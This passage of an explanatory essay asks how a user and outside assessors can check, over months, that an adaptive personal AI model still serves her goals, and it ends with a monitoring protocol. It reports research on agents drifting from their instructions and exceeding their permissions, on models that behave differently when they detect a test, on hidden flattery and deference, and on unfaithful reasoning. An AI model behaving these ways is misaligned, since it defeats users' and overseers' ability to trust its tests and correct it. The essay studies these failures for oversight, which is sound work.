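*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this field, describes a cycle in which engineers optimise a model and releasing it changes the data. Under certain conditions, the cycle settles at a point where new data give the engineers no reason to change the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. If Mara's assistant gets better at predicting her over six months, it may have learned what she wants, or she may have become more like its model of her.

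### When a person agrees with the AI's description

People can also come to see themselves as an AI describes them. The essay *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* (Kim, 2026) opens with a system that infers from someone's language that they are anxious, then changes its questions, explanations and recommendations to suit. When the person later reports anxiety, this doesn't prove that the system was right, because the system may have made them more anxious, or taught them to use the word "anxious" for a feeling they would otherwise have described differently.

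Kim distinguishes four things that the inference could change: the person's condition, their understanding of it, how they express it, and how institutions treat them. Someone could adopt the AI's description without feeling any different. This resembles a response shift, except that the AI has supplied the new meaning.

Judging systems by predictive accuracy alone can also favor a harmful system over a helpful one. Suppose a system predicts that someone will withdraw from other people. The prediction fails if the system then helps them avoid it, but comes true if the system responds by recommending fewer unfamiliar activities and the person becomes isolated.

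Kim proposes separating three steps that usually happen together, which are making an inference about a person, telling them about it, and using it to decide what to do. Researchers could randomly assign people to groups in which the AI stops after different steps. For example, the AI might infer that some users prefer quiet evenings to company, and researchers could ask those users about this preference six months later.

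| What happens to the inference | Users who later agree with it |
|---|---|
| The AI records it but keeps it hidden and does not act on it | 50% |
| The AI tells the user but does not act on it | 65% |
| The AI tells the user and acts on it | 75% |

In this example, telling people adds 15 points of agreement and acting on the inference adds another 10. A company that looked only at the last group would report 75% agreement, although only 50% of users agreed when the AI had neither told them nor acted on the inference.

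Kim also recommends *blinded* assessors, who do not know what the AI inferred. A doctor who has already read the AI's assessment cannot give an independent second opinion. But even with a blinded doctor, if the AI has spent weeks helping a patient interpret their feelings, the patient's answers to a new questionnaire may reflect the AI's interpretation. Kim suggests testing whether people move less towards the AI's inference when they can reject it or see alternatives.

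This is a proposal, and Kim reports no data from testing it. Carrying it out in full would sometimes be unethical, since researchers could not keep quiet about signs that someone was suicidal. It would also be difficult with a chatbot, which may respond differently to someone who seems sad without recording the inference that they are sad. Researchers could instead have a separate AI read the conversations and make the inferences, without showing them to the user or letting them affect the replies. But the chatbot could still reach similar conclusions and influence the user through its replies.

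## Checking over months that the assistant still serves the user's goals

Randomised trials measure average effects, but Mara needs to know whether her own assistant still serves her. She can check this periodically if she knows what to look for.

If the assistant keeps suggesting an early night when the user would rather go out, its record of her goals may be out of date. It may also have an accurate record but be optimising a proxy for those goals, or its behaviour may have drifted from its instructions.

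| Mismatch | Why it keeps suggesting an early night | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated record | Its record still puts sleep first, but Mara would now trade some sleep for company | Ask Mara for her goals afresh and compare her answer with the record | A change that the assistant caused, because her answer and the record may then agree |
| Proxy | The record is right, but the assistant earns reward for her sleep score | Track outcomes that the assistant does not optimise | Harm to anything nobody thought to track |
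| Drift | Months of talk about tiredness have pulled it away from its instructions | Give it the same test situations at intervals and compare its answers with its first ones | A fault that was there from the start, or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test |

The repairs differ too. Mara can correct an outdated record herself, and starting a new conversation may stop some kinds of drift, but only the company can change what it rewards.

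### Keeping the record of goals current

The simplest way to find out whether an assistant's record of a user's goals is outdated is to discuss it with the user. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of John, who asks a support agent to remind him of his exercise schedule and later stops keeping to it. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation. He says he hasn't but wants more variety, so they add swimming. A program with data only on the skipped sessions could not have distinguished a loss of motivation from a wish for variety.

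Data on behaviour have a further limit when the agent's job is to change behaviour, because they show what John does now, but he wants help with something he does not yet do. Chen and colleagues also hope that an open conversation will be less manipulative than hidden inference. That seems optimistic for an assistant that influences people mainly through conversation, and even John's agent suggested an answer in its first question. Their evidence comes from focus groups that discussed sample dialogues, so it does not show whether such dialogues keep a record accurate over months.

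Molinaro and colleagues propose keeping an explicit record of goals that links each task to the broader aim it serves and marks which goals the person has endorsed and which the AI has only inferred. The AI could suggest goals the person had forgotten to mention, but the person would decide which ones guide the AI. They cite a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-written goals that were equally relevant and better formulated.

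These labels would also help keep the assistant's guesses about Mara from being mistaken for her instructions. Without them, the assistant could infer in March that she "prefers quiet evenings" and record it, and by June the entry could look like something she had asked for.

A similar slide can begin with something the user actually said. In an example from *SPEAR*, a traveller tells a booking agent that a less convenient airport is fine if it saves at least $100. The agent saves this preference and the traveller keeps accepting it, so it becomes the default, even after a short journey to the airport matters more to them. *SPEAR* proposes letting users edit saved preferences and permissions, and asking them now and then whether an old trade-off still holds.

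Lin and colleagues want health agents to re-examine their assumptions in this way, which they call reflexivity. When later evidence conflicts with what the agent inferred about a person's preferences or risk tolerance, the agent should raise the inference with the person and revise it. The researchers suggest checking that the agent makes the revision and then acts on it. They also want the agent to ignore passing variation, so that one bad week does not change its understanding of someone's goals. The framework draws on about 40 earlier studies, but nobody has yet tested an agent built on it.

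Mara also needs the old versions of the record, each with a date. If the assistant has lowered what she expects of her friends, an accurate current record will contain the lower expectation.

### When the measure improves and the goal declines

Aarthy Nagarajan, who introduced the term *neuroadaptive overfitting* in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* in September 2026, gives it a definition that researchers could test. A brain-computer interface turns brain signals into text, movement or some other output, and AI increasingly completes or corrects what the signals leave unclear. Overfitting occurs when the AI's assistance, *a*, adapts over repeated use in such a way that

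Δ*P*(*a*) > 0 while Δ*G*(*a*) < 0

*P* is a short-term measure of performance, such as speed or reduced effort, and *G* is a lasting goal that the user or clinician specified in advance. For example, a language model that finishes sentences for someone who cannot speak may help them produce sentences faster, but the sentences may move away from what the person meant. A robotic aid may help a patient complete more exercises but do so much of the work that the patient learns less.

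Researchers have to specify *G* in advance because otherwise they could almost always find something that got worse. The definition also excludes both over-assistance, Nagarajan's term for help that was too strong from the start and never changed, and losses caused by misreading the brain signal.

Researchers could separate the effect of the assistance from errors in reading the signal by processing the same decoded signal with no completion, with ordinary completion, and with completion that responds to uncertainty. The user would then say which sentences express what they meant. Researchers can also reduce the assistance and measure what the user can still do, as in the withdrawal designs described earlier. If a patient can still make the movement with less help, the training has worked.

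Both tests could work for Mara's assistant, although with less control. The company could run two versions of the assistant on the same week of her data and ask her which suggestions better fit the goals in her record. But those data would include conversations that the assistant had already influenced, whereas researchers can keep a decoded brain signal the same in every condition.

Nagarajan also proposes a way to prevent the problem. A supervisory layer would choose a mode of assistance at each moment:

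*m*ₜ = π(*E*ₜ, *U*ₜ, *S*ₜ, *F*ₜ, *G*ₜ)

The inputs are the decoded evidence, the uncertainty about it, the stakes, the user's fatigue or effort, and the goals the user or clinician has set. The table adds invented examples for Mara.

| Mode | When the system uses it | What it does | Example for Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Intent is clear and little is at stake | Helps at once | Sends her usual bedtime reminder |
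| Guarded | There is moderate uncertainty | Offers alternatives or asks for a quick confirmation | Asks whether she wants to keep a dinner on a tiring day |
| Slow | Uncertainty or stakes are high | Asks explicitly, holds back or returns control | Leaves the qualification on her list until she removes it herself |

Fast help reduces fatigue and can make a device practical to use at home, so slower is not always better. The framework has no trial data, so no one knows whether a supervisory layer could judge uncertainty and stakes well enough to choose the right mode.

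Clinical studies so far could rarely have detected overfitting. In *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, Haag, Starke and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of closed-loop devices. Only 9 reported evaluating patients' quality of life before treatment, and only 15 afterwards. All the studies that used quality-of-life scales reported significant improvements, which is encouraging, but most of the 66 did not report evaluating quality of life at all.

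### Drift in the assistant itself

An assistant can also move away from a goal that nobody has changed. Researchers have measured this *goal drift* in agents, which are language models that use tools to act over many steps. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions told each model to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and news stories and emails then pushed it towards the other goal. The researchers scored drift as

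drift = φ_baseline − φ_pressure

where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its instructions. An agent that invested 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2.

All four models drifted to some degree. When the instructions only stated the goal of maximising profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. More forceful instructions reduced drift in every model. With those instructions, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words.

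Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better, but they can pick up drift from an earlier conversation. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across settings. A company does something similar when it upgrades Mara's assistant but keeps the memory of her old conversations.

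Menon and colleagues also tested changing the goal after 15 steps, by rewriting the instructions to favour low emissions over profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. A version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers did much better. So if Mara corrects her record, she still needs to check that the assistant acts on the correction.

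A single check at the start would miss this kind of drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini had instructions to put speed ahead of a security check, but the code contained comments in favor of the check. A second model looked for deliberate violations. It found none at first, but by the ninth task it found them in all ten runs.

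The agents were mostly willing to break instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy, so their drift could look like good behaviour. By analogy, if Mara has told a wellbeing assistant to leave her late nights alone, it might slowly start to object to them on health grounds. Its advice might be sensible, but it would no longer be following the goal she set.

Repeating a test a few times should usually reveal drift that is already present. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents exceed their permissions. In the three models that did this most, a task that led to drift at least once did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. A low drift score means little unless the assistant also completes its tasks, which one model that seemed safer rarely did.

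It also helps to identify the kind of drift. In *commitment drift*, a term from *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), the model is no longer working with the goal. In *binding drift*, the model still has the goal but has lost the link to the thing it is about. Mara's assistant might stop mentioning friends, or it might keep the goal of seeing friends but start counting a group chat as seeing them. Restating the goal might fix commitment drift, while binding drift calls for a definition of what counts as seeing friends.

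*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that there is no accepted line between drift and sensible adaptation. An assistant that stops suggesting evenings out while Mara has flu has adapted sensibly. When an assistant's answers differ from its first ones, someone therefore has to judge whether the change makes sense. The evidence comes from experiments on trading, hospital triage and office-style tasks, often with models that companies have since replaced. None followed an assistant through months of conversation with one person.

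### How far anyone can verify an objective

Drift tests compare how an assistant behaves now with how it behaved earlier, but they do not show what its original objective was. Researchers have tried to infer this from a model's behaviour, its written reasoning and its internal activity. All three can expose faults, but none can yet confirm that a model has the objective its makers intended.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a mathematical reason why behaviour is not enough. Let θ be a model that always serves its user and θ′ a model that does so only when it detects a test. For any results *D* that the tests could produce,

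*P*(*D* | θ) = *P*(*D* | θ′)

So no finite set of tests can tell them apart if the model can detect signs of testing and act on them. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small version of Llama to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implied. The tests are still useful for finding failures. The result is also a reason for Mara to watch outcomes in her own life, because a model would find it harder to recognise six ordinary months as a test.

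Investigators find some hidden behaviours more often than others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. They had an AI investigator question each model and make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts.

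The investigator reliably found flattery and attempts at emotional bonding through ordinary chat, because the models showed them in everyday replies. This suggests that users like Mara could notice them too. Excessive deference to users was harder to find. The investigator identified it in 17 of 64 runs by default, but in 41 when it could also read transcripts from a tool that runs long test conversations. Checks on a personal assistant should therefore include long conversations as well as single questions.

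Tools that read a model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models and made little difference on a harder one. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might use the same tools better.

Written reasoning is easier to read but may not show how the model reached its answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which only some steps of a model's reasoning affected its answer. It also warns that a capable model can settle on an answer first and write a plausible explanation afterwards. The reasoning may also become harder to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks moves a model's reasoning away from ordinary language. It also proves that developers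 cannot limit this drift without limiting the reward the model can expect to earn.

Asking the assistant about its objective doesn't settle whether it still serves the user's goals. Some models can learn to describe their own internal activity better than other models can describe it. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this advantage to a model already working in its own internal format, so the advantage isn't evidence that the model can introspect as people do.

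Companies have much more access to their models than users do, but they too can only estimate whether a model is misaligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not found, but lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) judges the overall risk of catastrophe to be probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Both documents are about catastrophic harm, and a model that poses no such danger could still be a poor guide to Mara's social life.

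Even strong evidence of a hidden objective would not show where the objective came from. According to *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), no experiment has yet shown that a deceptive objective belongs to a model itself, because signals from outside the model can explain the behaviour observed so far. The effect matters more to Mara than the origin, but the company would need to know the origin to decide whether to rewrite the instructions or retrain the model.

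### A protocol for Mara

Mara cannot verify the assistant's objective, so she should concentrate on results and the assistant's behavior. The protocol below combines the checks described so far, but nobody has tested the combination.

| Part | What Mara sets up in January |
|---|---|
| Reference goals | Her baseline record, to which she adds each later revision with its date, the reason and who first suggested it |
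| Hidden outcomes | Meetings with friends, progress on the qualification, and her rating of her social life, all kept where the assistant and the company cannot read them |
| Tests of the assistant | Ten fixed situations, which she tries both in a fresh conversation and with its usual memory |
| Review dates | Every 12 weeks, and after any major update to the model |
| Independent assessor | Someone she trusts who does not work for the company or use the same assistant |
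| Alarm thresholds | Numbers that she and the assessor fix in advance |
| Response | The steps that follow an alarm, including who may pause the assistant |

The goals Mara now endorses should guide what the assistant does today. Her January goals and the dated revisions help the assessor judge how it has behaved since January. Any revision the assistant first suggested should stay provisional until Mara has confirmed it away from the assistant.

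Hiding the outcomes from the assistant prevents it from improving the numbers without improving her life. If it could see the count of meetings, it might suggest a string of five-minute coffees. The outcomes can never be fully hidden, because an assistant that reads her calendar or hears about her week can work out much of the count. It matters more that the company does not reward the assistant for these numbers. At each review, a then-test can help show whether the standard she uses for her rating has changed.

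Testing the assistant with and without its memory helps locate the source of drift. If it gives good advice without memory and poor advice with it, something in the accumulated history is probably responsible. If the advice has changed in both cases since an earlier test, the company may have altered the model or its instructions.

The thresholds need some arithmetic, because repeated checks produce false alarms. Three outcomes and four reviews make 12 checks a year. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

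1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of checks. Each check then has about a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of any false alarm over the year is at most 5%. But a stricter threshold also misses more real changes. If we again assume that Mara's original 24 meetings in 12 weeks happen independently, the uncorrected threshold is 15 meetings or fewer, and the corrected one is 11 or fewer.

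| Mara's real rate of meetings | Chance of an alarm at 15 or fewer | Chance of an alarm at 11 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Four a fortnight (no change) | 3% | 0.3% |
| Three a fortnight | 29% | 5% |
| Two a fortnight | 84% | 46% |
| One a fortnight | Over 99% | 98% |

At a single review, the corrected threshold will almost certainly catch a fall to one meeting a fortnight, but it will miss a fall to two slightly more than half the time. Mara could use both thresholds. She could talk to the assessor if she counts 15 or fewer meetings, and pause the assistant if she counts 11 or fewer. Real meetings cluster around holidays and birthdays, so she should adjust the thresholds to how much her count varied before she began using the assistant.

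The assessor needs more than the company's own account. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. Mara's assessor should be able to see a sample of her conversations, the history of her goal record, and a plain statement of what the company rewards the assistant for. Most companies would probably resist providing that statement, and a friend would struggle to interpret it, so an outside organisation might have to check it once for all users.

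A clinician is the natural person to assess a brain stimulator, but also needs the right information. Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, cite a review in which only about 9% of studies of AI-enabled brain devices used any method of explaining the AI's output. They propose a dashboard that shows the recorded brain signals, the patient's activity and symptoms, and the current stimulation settings. It would also show the expected benefits and side effects of any change the AI recommends. A clinician could then notice if a brain signal was improving while the patient was getting worse.

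### What should follow an alarm

An alarm shows that something has changed, but the cause could be something other than the assistant, such as a friend's move abroad. The first steps in response should therefore be easy to undo.

1. **Pause.** The assistant stops adapting and sends only basic reminders that Mara chose herself. A patient with a brain stimulator would normally go back to fixed settings that a clinician had chosen, because switching it off could be dangerous.
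2. **Ask in a neutral state.** After a week or two without the evening conversations, the assessor asks Mara what she wants, at a time when she is rested and not in a crisis. She answers before seeing her old record.
3. **Find the mismatch.** The assessor compares her answer with the record, the hidden outcomes with the assistant's own measures, and the latest test answers with the first ones.
4. **Reverse.** Mara deletes mistaken inferences and restores earlier settings, and the company corrects the objective if that was the fault. Only the assistant has to go back. If Mara now prefers fewer evenings out for reasons that hold up, she can keep that preference.
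5. **Renew consent.** Before the assistant starts adapting again, Mara says which of her goals it may try to influence and in which direction.

The pause gives Mara a second point of view, though two weeks may be too short for a suppressed goal to return, and no state is perfectly neutral.

Mara also has to decide in January what happens if she objects to a pause. She could let the assessor impose one anyway for up to two weeks, which would be a mild self-binding directive. A short limit seems right because she remains competent throughout and the assessor could be wrong.

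### What the checking costs

This is a lot to ask of someone who wanted help with her sleep. Molinaro and colleagues note that people value taking an active part in setting their goals at work but do not necessarily reflect on their priorities regularly. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent can overburden tired or vulnerable users if it keeps deferring to them. The full protocol therefore makes sense only for assistants that adapt over months and deal with important parts of a person's life. A medication reminder needs little more than an occasional question about whether the schedule is still right.

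Companies could reduce the work by monitoring conversations automatically. This can reveal a trend across conversations that no single one would show. *Long-term Measurements* gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts. But the paper cautions that scores inferred from someone's language may only weakly approximate their psychological state. Such monitoring would also give the company an even more detailed picture of its users.

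Mara's own records raise a smaller privacy problem, which is that her friends have not agreed to appear in them. She can count meetings without recording names or what people said. The assessor will still learn a good deal about her, so she has reason to choose that person carefully and share only summaries where they are enough.

Besides wasting time, a false alarm that leads to a pause could take away something that is helping Mara, and several needless pauses might lead her to ignore a justified one. This is the main argument for the two thresholds, because a conversation with the assessor is much less disruptive than a pause.

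A more basic objection is that frequent questions can themselves change a person's goals. Molinaro and colleagues cite experimental evidence that monitoring progress helps people reach their goals. If a review reminds Mara that she has not seen her friends, she may call one that evening. The review would then help sustain that goal, and the assistant would look less harmful than it would have been without the checks.

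She can limit this by relying on counts that don't require asking questions, wording any questions neutrally and holding reviews only four times a year. A company with many users could also measure the effect by giving a random group fewer reviews and comparing its goals with those of the other users at the end of the year. The objection is strongest when the assistant asks the questions, because it could choose timing or wording that favours the answer that benefits it. A question from the assessor on a known date also influences Mara, but she knows when to expect it and can disagree with it.

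### Fiduciary duties as a backstop

Few users will run a protocol like this one, and those who do will need the company's cooperation. The law already deals with a similar problem in the case of doctors and lawyers. They hold power and private information that their patients and clients cannot easily monitor, so they have *fiduciary duties*, which require them to act in those people's interests.

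Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose such duties for AI that reads and acts on brain signals. Their example is a paralysed person whose interface picks up both conscious intentions and unconscious preparatory signals to guide a robotic arm. The same access could let the system steer the person's choices for someone else's benefit before the person noticed. The researchers would build loyalty, care and confidentiality into the system through its training and a "guardian model", and support them with legislation, oversight bodies and changes to how companies are run.

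For Mara's assistant, a duty of loyalty would forbid the company from sacrificing her goals to increase the time she spends in the app. A duty of care would require the company to look for harm and respond to alarms, and a duty of confidentiality would limit what it could do with her conversations. The case for these duties is somewhat weaker for a chatbot than for a brain implant, because Mara can read everything the assistant tells her. But she cannot see what the company rewarded the assistant for, or what the assistant might have told her instead.

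A duty to serve Mara's interests does not specify whether her January goals or her June goals define those interests. A company could sincerely believe that quiet evenings were good for her. The duties would protect her better from clear conflicts of interest than from honest mistakes about what she wants. A guardian model would be as hard to verify as any other model.

Their main advantage is that a court could examine what the company measured, what it rewarded, and what it did when a user's outcomes got worse, without having to discover the model's objective. Mara's dated goals and hidden outcomes would then give the court evidence which the company had neither written nor optimised.
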